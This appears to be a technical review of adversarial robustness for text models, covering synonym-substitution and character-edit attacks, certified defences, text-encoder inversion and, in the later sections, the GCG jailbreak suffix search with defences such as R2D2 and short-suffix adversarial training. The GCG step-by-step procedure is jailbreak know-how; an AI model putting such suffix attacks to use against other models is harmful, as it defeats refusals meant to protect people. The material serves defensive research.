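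These results date from 2019 and concern small networks. Chen and Ji (2022) review later work in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*. Researchers extended the bounds to transformers but struggled to keep them tight for networks as complex as BERT. Another certification method does not depend on the network's structure and works with larger language models, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered text. Other researchers trained against the worst point in the convex hull, which does not provide a guarantee.

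### Whether substitutes keep the meaning

Adversarial training keeps the original label after a substitution, so if the substitution changes the correct label, the model learns a wrong one. Morris and colleagues asked human judges to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved a passage's meaning, and set 4 ("agree") as the standard. TextFooler's sentences averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one favourable review, TextFooler changed a "riveting" and "romantic ride" to a "baffling" and "sappy motorbike", so a classifier that labels the new sentence negative is arguably correct.

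Tightening TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and adding a grammar checker cut its success rate from over 80% to under 20%. Some of the remaining cases are real model failures. In one, changing "film" to "films" in a sentence that tells readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive. Training on TextFooler's original examples lowered the model's accuracy, while training on the stricter ones did not, as one would expect if many of the original examples had wrong labels.

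Masked language models can propose words that fit the context but change the meaning, such as "bad" for "good" in "the acting was good". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) collected ratings of 100 word pairs per attack without context and another 100 with the surrounding words. It concluded that taking the 48 or 50 most probable candidates from a masked model does not work without a separate limit on word similarity. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common ways of generating substitutes all produce a large share of words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

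*Double Perturbation* (2021) reported a milder result. It asked annotators for the sentiment of sentences before and after a substitution from counter-fitted lists. Their answers stayed the same for 85% of original test sentences and for 71% of the altered sentences that the method had found to be vulnerable. Keeping the same sentiment is a weaker requirement than preserving meaning, but it is enough for reusing a sentiment label. Changed answers for 29% of the vulnerable sentences are still a lot of label noise, though some of it may come from annotators who would have been inconsistent without a substitution.

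The largest of these human studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), showed 378 people more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. They recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered and identified the exact altered word in 52.38% of cases. These figures are evidence against treating substitutions as imperceptible, but weaker evidence against training on them, because a model can still learn something useful from a clumsy sentence with the right label.

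The product form also creates a difficulty because each list is based on comparing one word with its substitutes, while the attacker may change many words at once. If each swap independently had a 95% chance of preserving the label, 20 swaps would preserve it only about 36% of the time.

Jia and colleagues also considered making a model robust by giving all neighbouring words the same vector. But neighbours have further neighbours, and these chains joined 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single class that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words, nearly half the vocabulary, had no neighbours. The chains show that even lists designed to keep antonyms apart do not divide the vocabulary into groups with one meaning each. They do not by themselves rule out using the lists to define perturbations, because balls around images also form chains,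 and robust training only requires the model's answer to stay constant around each training example.

### Effects on explanations

Researchers have examined models trained on substitutions mainly through attributions, here computed for each input word. Ordinary text classifiers have fragile attributions. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, searched for substitutions that change the attributions as much as possible without changing the predicted class. Replacing "press" with "hit" in "press the delete key" left the classifier 95% confident in the same class, but the correlation between the old and new attributions was −0.05.

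Chen and Ji asked whether adversarial training makes a model give the same answer for the same reasons. Their example is a model that classifies a review correctly before and after an attack but relies on "clever" in the original and "cinema" in the altered version. They trained four kinds of network on four text classification datasets, using adversarial examples from TextFooler or PWWS, an attack based on WordNet. They used Kendall's tau to compare the attributions for each original sentence and its altered version. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

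That makes 32 comparisons between an ordinary model and its adversarially trained counterpart. Accuracy under attack rose in all 32, but explanations did not reliably become more stable. The agreement between attributions rose in 14 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same to two decimal places in 6. With BERT on a news dataset attacked by TextFooler, accuracy under attack rose from 11.84% to 30.67% while Kendall's tau fell from 0.39 to 0.25.

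Chen and Ji's method, FLAT, learns an importance score for every word in the vocabulary and penalises differences between the scores of a word and its substitute. It raised agreement above that of both other models in every comparison. But the improvement comes from an extra term in the training objective that optimises almost exactly what the test measures.

One of their examples also shows how bad substitutes complicate the test. TextFooler changed "Jacquot's Tosca is a treat" to "Jacquot's Tosca is a cure". The adversarially trained network relied mainly on "treat" in the first sentence and on "is" in the second, while the FLAT network's attributions stayed consistent. But "cure" is hardly a synonym of "treat" here, so a reader might also stop relying on that word. Consistent attributions are desirable only if the two words have the same meaning in the sentence.

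In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) applied the attack on attributions to medical text. They compared ordinary models, models trained adversarially on substitutes from masked language models, and models trained directly against changes in their attributions. The scores below are the cosine similarity between Integrated Gradients attributions before and after the attack, so higher scores mean more stable attributions.

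| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Attribution-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts on cancer | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Patients' drug reviews | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 0.00 | 0.00 | no result |

Adversarial training helped clearly on only one dataset. With three other attribution methods, it raised the similarity by 0.02 to 0.18, always less than the standard deviation of the ordinary model's scores. The substitutes were doubtful here too. One attack changed a patient's "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction", a different side effect, but a medical similarity model still gave the two texts a score of 0.93.

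A more direct claim about robust features comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*. They cite the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues and aim to filter out non-robust features without training on attacks. Between BERT's output and the classifier they insert a narrow layer T and train with the loss

L = L_CE + β · D_KL[ P(T|X) ‖ Q(T) ]

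L_CE is the usual classification loss. The other term measures how far the layer's distribution for the input X is from a fixed distribution Q, which sets an upper limit on how much information about X gets through. A larger β lets less information through. When TextFooler could change at most 15% of the words, accuracy under attack rose from 0.8% to 52.2% on IMDB and from 25.3% to 37.6% on SST-2, with almost no change in accuracy on unaltered text.

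These gains don't show that the layer removes non-robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Non-robust features still predict the label, and the loss favours keeping predictive features. Because it includes no attacker or perturbation set, the loss doesn't single out the features that an attacker could flip. When several features carry the same information, the layer may drop a robust one as readily as a non-robust one.

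Zhang and colleagues also measured word significance. They removed each word's embedding in turn, recorded the change in the probability of the label, and added up the normalised scores of the words that human annotators had given the same sentiment as the sentence. On TextFooler's examples from SST-2, the total was −7.9% for the baseline and 4.6% for their model. On 200 selected examples, it was −3.6% and 23.7%. Their model seems to make better use of sentiment words, but it also classified 92.0% of the selected examples correctly, against 7.3% for the baseline, and they note that the score rises with accuracy. The test therefore cannot separate the use of robust features from higher accuracy.

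### Comparison with the L2 ball

Substitution sets serve some of the six functions that the L2 ball serves for images. Every member is a string that someone could type, unless a convex hull or a box replaces the set. The lists and the limit on changed words can be fixed before training, so the scale of the perturbation doesn't depend on the trained model. One procedure produces the lists for all inputs, but it gives some words eight substitutes and others none, so the attacker's power varies greatly from sentence to sentence. Gradients can guide the search only through approximations, and substitutions often change the correct label.

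Substitution sets fail most seriously on the requirement that they contain no human list of what is meaningful. WordNet and HowNet are such lists, and counter-fitted vectors incorporate knowledge of synonyms and antonyms. Masked language models avoid hand-made lists, but they can replace "good" with "bad", and fixing this reintroduces a separate standard of similarity. So far, the lists that preserve the label most reliably also contain the most human judgement about meaning.

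Using a substitution list changes what robust features can reveal. The L2 ball includes no such list, so it was a discovery that robust image models learned recognisable features. If a text model learns to treat "superb" and "excellent" alike after training on a list that pairs them, it has learned what the list specified. The same training does not directly discourage the model from using cues outside the list. If a director's name predicts favourable reviews and has no substitutes, it counts as a robust feature. So does the number of words in the review, because one-for-one substitutions cannot change it.

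## Character edits and a test on text encoders

Typing errors suggest a perturbation set that needs no list of synonyms. The edit distance d(x, x′) between two strings, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the least number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. "Helo" and "Hallo" are each one edit from "Hello", and "Haloo" is two edits away. The perturbation set contains every string within k edits of the original:

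S_k(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ k }

Of all the sets proposed for discrete text, the set of strings within a fixed edit distance looks most like a ball, because edit distance is a true metric. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that it is symmetric, so x lies in the ball around x′ whenever x′ lies in the ball around x. Lists of nearest neighbours lack this property, because "splendid" can be among the eight nearest neighbours of "superb" without the reverse being true. Symmetry can also fail for edit distance if the attacker may use only some of the three edit operations, which *AdaptDel* (2025) allows for. With deletions alone, "cat" can become "at" but not the reverse.

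The edit-distance ball shares other properties with the L2 ball. The same rule applies to every input, every member is a string someone could type, the definition doesn't depend on a human-made list of meanings, and k means the same thing for every text model.

A fixed k does affect short texts more. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) tried every possible single edit on small classifiers. On AG-News, a dataset of news articles sorted into four topics, the texts that survived every edit averaged 248 characters, and the others 221. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, the averages were 110 and 93.

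Suppose a classifier adds up one weight per word and gives unknown strings a weight of zero. If "superb" has weight 2.0, a character edit that misspells it as "suprb" removes all 2.0. Deleting the space between two words removes both weights, so k edits can cancel up to 2k words. A prediction is therefore robust if many scattered words support it, and non-robust if it depends on only one or two. The classifier can also become more robust by learning to give "suprb" the same weight as "superb", much as a human reader would. It can learn to do the same for a misspelled director's name, so irrelevant cues can also be robust to character edits.

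### When one edit changes the word

The ball fails most clearly on the requirement that the label stay the same. Changing "not" to "now" takes one edit and can reverse the verdict of a review. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in attacks on the captions given to an image generator. Single edits turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas". The generator correctly drew what the new captions described, so these were not valid adversarial examples.

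Following earlier work, they therefore adopted the rule that an edit may not create a new English word. Their code instead requires the altered text to contain fewer English words than the original. This also forbids harmless edits that leave the count unchanged, and it seems to allow "some one" to become "someone". The check also misses English words that aren't in its dictionary, and one permitted edit changed "grass" to "grads".

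The rule makes the definition of a robust feature depend on a human-made list again, though this list is a dictionary, which records only which strings are words, not which words mean the same. The permitted strings can still look odd. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) argues that the symbols and digits inserted in training against character noise are unlike what real users type, and it studies ordinary misspellings, changes of case and paraphrases instead.

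### Searching the ball

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to generate every one-character edit of a string. The method adds a blank before, between and after the string's n characters, which gives 2n + 1 positions. It then puts any character, or a blank, in one position and removes the leftover blanks. Filling a blank inserts a character, and blanking out a character deletes it. With an alphabet of A characters, this produces at most (2n + 1)(A + 1) strings. A 50-character sentence with 60 possible characters has at most 6,161 strings for one edit and about 39 million for two.

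Their attack, Charmer, searches this set greedily. It tests a space at every position and keeps the 20 positions where this raises the loss most. It then tries every character at those positions and keeps the edit with the highest loss. It repeats this until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out. Charmer uses no gradients, and a version with projected gradient steps performed worse.

When only one character edit is allowed, a computer can try every possible edit, so Charmer's search can be checked against the exact worst case. Few other attacks on text allow such a check. In the experiments on small classifiers, accuracy under Charmer was never more than 0.2 percentage points above accuracy under the exhaustive search.

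Charmer fooled BERT on every SST-2 sentence that BERT had classified correctly, using 1.47 character edits on average. TextFooler, which replaces whole words, succeeded on 95.16% of them and changed about 17 characters. With only one edit allowed, Charmer still succeeded on 64.02%. Adversarial training on single edits lowered that rate to 20.34%, but it also reduced accuracy on unaltered sentences from 92.43% to 87.20%.

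A spelling corrector that groups similar spellings together before the model reads them worked on only a small part of the edit-distance ball. It held Charmer to a success rate of 0.96% when the attacker could use only lower-case English letters, could not change short words or the first or last letter of any word, and could not edit the same word twice. When the researchers dropped only the restriction to lower-case letters, Charmer's success rate rose to 98.09%.

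### Guarantees under edit distance

Jia and colleagues' interval bounds for word substitutions do not work for character edits. The bounds require inputs of fixed length, and insertions and deletions change the length. Even with replacements alone, any character may appear at any position, so the box around the permitted embeddings contains every sentence of the same length.

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, limits how fast the model's output can change. The margin g(x) is the score of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival. If a constant G satisfies

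|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G · d(x, x′)

for all pairs of strings, then fewer than g(x)/G edits cannot change the prediction. For a convolutional network, they computed such a constant by multiplying a bound for each layer. The embedding layer contributes the largest length of any character's vector or the largest distance between two of them, because an insertion or deletion adds or removes a whole vector and a replacement exchanges one for another. During training, they divided each layer by its bound to keep G at or below 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such bounds, describes edit distance as a principled basis for extending them to text, where the usual norms do not directly apply.

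The best AG-News model classified 74.80% of unaltered texts correctly. LipsLev certified 38.80% of texts for one edit and 13.93% for two, while the exact check showed that 62.07% withstood every possible one-character edit. The bound is therefore loose. The constraint also lowers accuracy. On SST-2, these networks reached between 63% and 67% in validation, against 86% to 89% with ordinary training. The method does not cover transformers, because their output can change arbitrarily fast as the input changes. Their tokenisers are another difficulty, since changing one character can split a word into different tokens.

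Randomised deletion does not require analysing the network. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced it for sequences in general, and *CERT-ED* (2024) applied it to text. The model classifies many copies of a text, each with random tokens deleted, and the most frequent answer becomes the output. Suppose each token is deleted with probability p and the attacker replaces r tokens. With probability pʳ, all the replaced tokens are deleted and the attack has no effect, so the probability of any answer can change by at most 1 − pʳ. For p = 0.9 and r = 3, this is about 0.27, so an answer with probability 0.8 keeps its majority. The guarantee is statistical, because sampling only estimates these probabilities. In *CERT-ED* it is also measured in token edits rather than character edits, and a single typing error may count as several token edits.

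### Training a text encoder with LEAF

The closest text counterpart to the experiments on robust image encoders is LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), from *Robustness in Both Domains*. It retrains CLIP's caption encoder on the label-free objective used for its image encoder, with edits in place of pixel changes:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over x′ ∈ S_k(xᵢ) ∩ C(xᵢ) of ‖f₀(xᵢ) − f_θ(x′)‖₂²

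Here f₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, f_θ is the encoder being trained, and C(xᵢ) contains the strings that the word rule allows. Because the new encoder's vectors stay close to the original ones, it can replace the old encoder in an image generator without retraining the generator. But if an edit changes "bear" to "beer", this loss trains the encoder to give "beer" the vector for "bear".

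Charmer is too slow for this inner maximisation, so LEAF uses a cheaper search with a fixed number of trials, ρ:

1. It picks ρ random positions in the caption, tests a space at each, and keeps the position with the highest loss.
2. It tests ρ random characters at that position and keeps the one with the highest loss.
3. Whenever an edit breaks the word rule, it goes back to the unaltered caption.

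The main models used k = 1 and ρ = 50, so each search took 100 evaluations regardless of caption length. A batch of 128 captions took LEAF 3.23 seconds, compared with 15.17 for the fastest version of Charmer and 118.19 for the standard one. In a trial on a smaller encoder, all three led to accuracy under attack of between 59.8% and 60.2%. LEAF is fast enough to run a new search at each training step, as adversarial training on images does. Its main runs made 30 passes over 80,000 captions.

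Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues measured robustness on AG-News by comparing each article's vector with those of four pictures, one per topic. They also measured accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs, which depends on the text encoder too because CLIP compares each photograph with captions naming the possible classes. All the models below have the same adversarially trained image encoder. The attack on AG-News makes one edit and is not restricted by the word rule.

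| Edits used to train the text encoder | ImageNet, unaltered | AG-News, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 44.5% |
| One random edit, word rule | 74.7% | 54.4% |
| One edit, ρ = 50, word rule | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| One edit, ρ = 50, no rule | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| Two edits, ρ = 2, no rule | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Two edits, ρ = 50, no rule | 53.3% | 67.8% |

The main model raised accuracy under attack by 18.7 points, to 63.2% (63.3% in the paper's introduction), and accuracy on unaltered articles barely changed. Training on random edits alone raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, more than half of that gain, so a large part of the benefit comes from training on misspellings of any kind.

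Training with the strong search but without the word rule made ImageNet results much worse. The researchers examined ten classes and found that the vectors of the class captions moved closer together as ρ and k increased. This is consistent with training pulling "bear" and "beer" together, but it does not prove that such pairs are the cause. The rule also weakens the training because it leaves many captions unchanged. With two edits and a very weak search, training without the rule did slightly better on both measures than the main model. These results show that strong training without the rule is harmful, but not that the rule is necessary for a good compromise between the two measures.

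Training improved the text encoder's resistance to change less than the image encoder's. For the smallest of the three main text encoders, training lowered the largest squared distance found between the original and altered vectors from 58.4 to 23.6 with the word rule (a factor of 2.5) and from 82.6 to 41.7 without it (a factor of 2). For the matching image encoder, with a pixel radius of 2/255, training lowered this distance from 789.7 to 56.4 (a factor of 14).

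### Reconstructing captions from their vectors

The researchers then asked whether robust text encoders would be easier to invert, as robust image encoders are. They took 100 captions from MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, and computed the vector f(x) for each caption x. Starting from random tokens, they used 3,000 steps of a gradient-based method to search for a string x′ that maximized the cosine similarity between f(x′) and f(x).

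Word recall is the percentage of the original words that reappear in the reconstruction, in any order, and token recall is the same for tokens. BLEU, a machine translation score that runs here from 0 to 100, also depends on word order. Each cell gives the ordinary encoder's result first, then the robust encoder's.

| Encoder | Cosine similarity | Word recall | Token recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
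| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.89 → 0.95 | 34.4% → 46.4% | 38.9% → 52.0% | 8.3 → 12.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.86 → 0.93 | 33.5% → 49.0% | 34.1% → 50.3% | 8.9 → 13.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 43.7% → 54.8% | 48.1% → 60.6% | 5.6 → 12.2 |

Word recall rose by 11 to 16 percentage points on all three encoders. BLEU stayed low, so the search recovered many words but rarely their order. For the caption "A clean kitchen with the windows white and open", the robust ViT-g/14 produced text describing a clean and white kitchen with windows, which applies "white" to the kitchen instead of the windows. The researchers suggest that this happens because CLIP treats captions largely as unordered collections of words, as earlier work found.

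They conclude that the robust encoders are "more easily invertible and interpretable". The table supports "invertible" much better than "interpretable". On images, the search matched the target vector even with ordinary encoders, so the noise it produced was evidence about the encoder. On text, the search fell short with ordinary encoders, reaching average scores between 0.86 and 0.94 when the original caption would score exactly 1. Robust training may have made the vectors reflect the words more faithfully, or it may only have made the search easier, and this test cannot distinguish between the two.

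A trained inverter would help to separate them. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) re-examines one such method, Vec2Text, which trains a second model to guess a text from its vector. The method then computes the vector of the guess and uses the difference between the two vectors to correct the guess, repeating this several times. The original Vec2Text paper, which studied encoders without adversarial training, claimed in its title that embeddings reveal almost as much as the text itself. If so, a failed direct search does not mean that the information is missing. Testing the encoders trained on random edits would also show how much of the improvement depends on the worst-case search.

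Invertibility is only one sense of "interpretable". An encoder that stored every word of a caption in a scrambled code would be perfectly invertible, even if none of its coordinates meant anything to a person. A model could also be easy to understand but impossible to invert, for example if it reduced a review to a single sentiment score. The caption test examines the whole output vector and does not examine individual neurons, directions or circuits. It also concerns encoders that produce one vector per caption, while a generative language model predicts a token at every position. No independent group appears to have repeated the test or extended it to generative models.

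## Optimised suffixes

The best-known automated attack on chat models adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, after the text a person wrote. Unlike character edits, it leaves that text unchanged. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used suffixes to make models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Attacks with this aim are known as jailbreaks.

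For a prompt x and a vocabulary V, the perturbation set is

S_L(x) = { x ⊕ s : s ∈ V^L }

where ⊕ joins two strings and V^L contains every string of L tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a length of 20 give 32,000²⁰ members, about 10⁹⁰. They include lines of verse and sentences that withdraw the request, but nearly all of them are gibberish.

Every member of the set is exactly L insertions away from the prompt, so none is a smaller change than another. Distances between tokens don't help either. In the one-hot vectors that HotFlip uses, with a single 1 per token, any two different tokens are √2 apart, so "cat" is as far from "dog" as from a semicolon. The budget L limits only the amount of added text, and 20 tokens can be twice as long as the request.

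Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) argue in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that requiring a changed input to stay close to the original has little purpose here. This requirement keeps changes to an image hard to notice, but nobody inspects a prompt before a chat model processes it. Length is hardly a limit either, because models accept very long inputs. Jain and colleagues propose limiting the attacker's computation instead, measured in model evaluations.

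The added text can change the meaning of the whole input, so training has to preserve the desired behaviour instead. For a harmful request, this behaviour is assumed to be a refusal, whatever text follows. That assumption can fail, as with the suffix "Nevermind, tell me a joke", which Zou and colleagues mention, because a willing answer is then appropriate. They therefore designed their attack to make the model begin its response by agreeing to the original request and repeating it.

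### Searching for a suffix with GCG

Zou and colleagues' search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), works for any objective that gives a loss. Suppose the prompt is "What is two plus two", the right answer is "four", and the attacker may add two tokens. The loss is −log p("four"), and the inner maximisation looks for the two tokens that raise it most. Starting from an arbitrary suffix, GCG repeats four steps:

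1. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position. This gives HotFlip's swap score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It makes a shortlist of the k highest-scoring tokens for each position.
3. It samples B swaps, each with a random position and a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on all B altered strings and keeps the one with the highest loss.

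The example below uses invented numbers. The current suffix is "table lamp" and the loss is 0.05, so the model gives "four" a probability of about 95%.

| Sampled swap | Loss predicted by the gradient | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| "table" → "minus" | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| "table" → "plus" | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| "lamp" → "five" | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "lamp" → "maths" | 0.40 | 0.04 |

GCG keeps "plus lamp", which lowers the probability of "four" to about 50%, although the gradient favoured "minus". The next round might change "lamp" to "one". The loss would then be very high, but the sum in the prompt would be two plus two plus one, so "four" would be wrong. The search cannot distinguish this from a real failure of the model.

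A jailbreak uses the same steps but maximises the probability of a chosen opening to the answer. GCG also has harmless uses in interpretability research. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) adapted it to find text that strongly activates a chosen part of a model, and *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) did the same for directions found by sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

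Cardoso and colleagues also measured how well GCG searches. They sampled swaps from shortlists of 1,024 tokens and recorded which improved the string. Tokens near the top of the shortlist produced improvements only slightly more often than those near the bottom, though they accounted for more of the largest gains. Repeated runs from the same starting string gave different results. On a set of directions chosen to be difficult, the gap between the best and worst run was typically 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text.

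GCG therefore finds an effective suffix, but not necessarily one close to the worst in the perturbation set. For single-character edits, researchers could compare a greedy search with an exhaustive one, but nobody can enumerate 10⁹⁰ suffixes. A failed GCG attack may mean that the model is robust or that the search missed a suffix that works.

### The cost of a training loop

Most of GCG's computation goes into the B model runs in step 4. Jain and colleagues allowed attackers the 513,000 model evaluations that Zou and colleagues had used to optimise a 20-token suffix over 500 steps on two models, which is 513 evaluations per step for each model. In adversarial training on images, an attack needs only one to five gradient computations. Jain and colleagues estimate that the text attack takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation.

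*HarmBench* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for jailbreaks and defences, introduced a training method that uses less compute, called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). GCG took 20 minutes to produce one test case for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 graphics processor, so instead of starting each search afresh, R2D2 kept a pool of 180 test cases and continued to improve them as the model changed. Each training step drew eight cases from the pool, applied five GCG steps to each and then updated the model. Every 50 training steps, R2D2 reset a random 20% of the pool to keep the cases varied.

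The run took 16 hours for 500 training steps on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. It used 4,000 updated test cases. Generating them from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would have taken about 1,333 GPU-hours. The saving depends on the model changing slowly enough for an old suffix to remain a good starting point.

If t is the answer that the attack aims for and f(t | x) is its probability given the altered prompt x, R2D2 trains on two losses:

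L_away = −log(1 − f(t | x))  and  L_toward = −log f(refusal | x)

The method also adds an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations. GCG searches for a suffix that raises f(t | x). This also raises the away loss, so the search is a true inner maximisation for that loss. It is only a substitute for one on the toward loss, because the suffix that makes t most likely need not be the one that makes the refusal least likely.

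Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in this way and compared it mainly with Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but no adversarial training. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust models at the time. Every attack tested succeeded less often against the R2D2 model than against Zephyr. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until another complies. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model.

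The amount of computation required still limits this kind of training. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) write that generating discrete attacks during training is often impractical, and they build on methods that perturb embeddings instead.

### Training on short suffixes

The theory in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the required length of the training suffixes grows only with the square root of the attack's length.

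The proof concerns a much simpler system than a chat model. A one-layer linear transformer receives N solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker appends M further examples and may move the input of each by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. After training with M_train appended examples, the model's worst-case error on M_test of them is at most

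O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where d is the number of input dimensions. The last term stays the same if M_train grows in proportion to √M_test. If training on 5 appended examples gave enough protection against 25, training on 10 should give a similar bound against 100.

The result has two gaps. First, training in the proof minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, not the loss itself. Second, the appended examples move within a ball, while a suffix token can be anything in the vocabulary. Fu and colleagues address the second gap by treating each suffix token as a change from a blank token, which moves a one-hot vector by √2. But a ball of that radius contains many points that are not tokens as well as every token, so the theory describes a continuous attack more closely than a search over strings.

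They tested the prediction on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacking with suffixes of 5 to 120. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of every suffix attack by at least 30%. Against Mistral-7B trained this way, GCG succeeded on between 6% and 11% of requests, and its success did not clearly rise as the attack suffix grew from 5 to 120 tokens.

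GCG's success rate correlated with √M_test/M_train at above 0.7 on all five models. The correlation was less consistent for other suffix attacks. For two of them, training had often reduced success to almost zero, leaving little variation to explain. For another, the correlation was about 0.7 on three models but zero on Llama-3-8B.

These tests support training on short suffixes more strongly than they support the square-root law. The attack's success rate stayed steady as the suffix grew from 5 to 120 tokens, which suggests that length made little difference once training used 20-token suffixes. The search may explain part of this result. GCG ran for 500 steps at every length, which allows 25 swaps per position in a 20-token suffix but only about four in a 120-token one, so it searched the much larger set of long suffixes far less thoroughly.

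Cutting the suffix from 50 tokens to 20 shortened Vicuna-7B's training by only about a third, from 20.4 hours to 13.8. Regardless of suffix length, training required 9.6 million candidate evaluations, because it attacked eight requests at each of 125 training steps, and each attack ran 150 GCG steps with 64 candidates per step.

Training also helped against some attacks that use no suffix. A hand-written role-play prompt succeeded on 76% of requests to Vicuna-7B before training and on none after training with 20-token suffixes. PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 42%, but it was 55% after training with 50-token suffixes, so longer suffixes gave no further protection against it.

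### Whether suffixes use real features

A gibberish suffix that changes a model's answer might exploit a quirk of that model's weights. It might also contain patterns that are useful for prediction, as Ilyas and colleagues argue the noise in altered images does. If so, suffixes found on different models should have something in common.

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether suffixes from different source models activate the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They passed the suffixes through one model with an SAE, listed the most active features for each, and compared the lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.36 between suffixes from different source models and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. They concluded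 that attacks converge on a shared set of features, which would explain why some suffixes also work on other models.

A comparison in the paper's appendix weakens this conclusion. Random texts had an average index of 0.33 with each other, almost as high as that of the suffixes. BEAST, the other attack in the table, builds a suffix by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

| Attack and SAE model | Between suffixes | Between random texts | Suffix and random text |
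|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Gemma-9B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| GCG, LLaMA-8B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| GCG, Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BEAST, Gemma-9B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| BEAST, LLaMA-8B | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| BEAST, Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| All | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

For two lists of 100 features, an index of 0.36 means about 53 shared features, 0.33 means about 50, and 0.09 means about 17. LLaMA-8B was the only model on which suffixes resembled each other clearly more than random texts did. The low figures in the last column show that suffixes and random texts activate different features, but comparing recipes with contracts would probably give the same pattern. The features that suffixes share may reflect what optimised gibberish looks like instead of what makes it work. Comparing successful suffixes with failed ones, or with suffixes optimised for a harmless answer,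 would help separate these explanations.

The same study also found little transfer between models to explain. GCG succeeded on a median of 55% of requests when the suffix was optimised against the model under attack, and on 8.75% when it came from another model. Even a large overlap would not show that the features are useful, because useful features must predict the right response on ordinary prompts.

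Cardoso and colleagues provide better evidence that gibberish can activate real features. Three raters, one of them an author, scored optimised strings for 60 SAE directions from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches ordinary examples). For plain GCG, activation correlated with rating at 0.645, and strings that activated a direction more than any ordinary text did were mostly interpretable. Penalising improbable text did not noticeably improve the ratings.

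This shows that GCG can find a meaningful pattern when the objective specifies one direction. A jailbreak objective specifies only the answer, so, as Cardoso and colleagues point out, a suffix can work through several mechanisms at once, such as suppressing refusal and diverting the model's attention.

### What a robust feature becomes

When the perturbation set is all suffixes of L tokens, a robust feature is a property of the request that still predicts the right response whichever suffix is added. A sum of word weights is a poor candidate because added tokens can lower it. Suppose positive weights favour refusal, the most harmful word in a request has weight 2.0, and the lowest weight in the vocabulary is −0.5. An attacker who adds 20 copies of the lowest-weighted token subtracts 10 from the sum. If the score is instead the highest weight in the text, it stays at 2.0 or more whatever the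 attacker adds. Training against suffixes should therefore favour detectors that added text cannot suppress.

In most chat models, the hidden activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. A suffix cannot change the activations at the request's tokens, so every feature computed there is robust to suffixes even before adversarial training. The suffix can only affect later positions, including those where the answer begins. Training has to change how these positions use the request, but it does not directly make the request's features more meaningful. If most harmful requests in the training data began with "Write", features for that word would be just as robust to a suffix as features for the harmful content.

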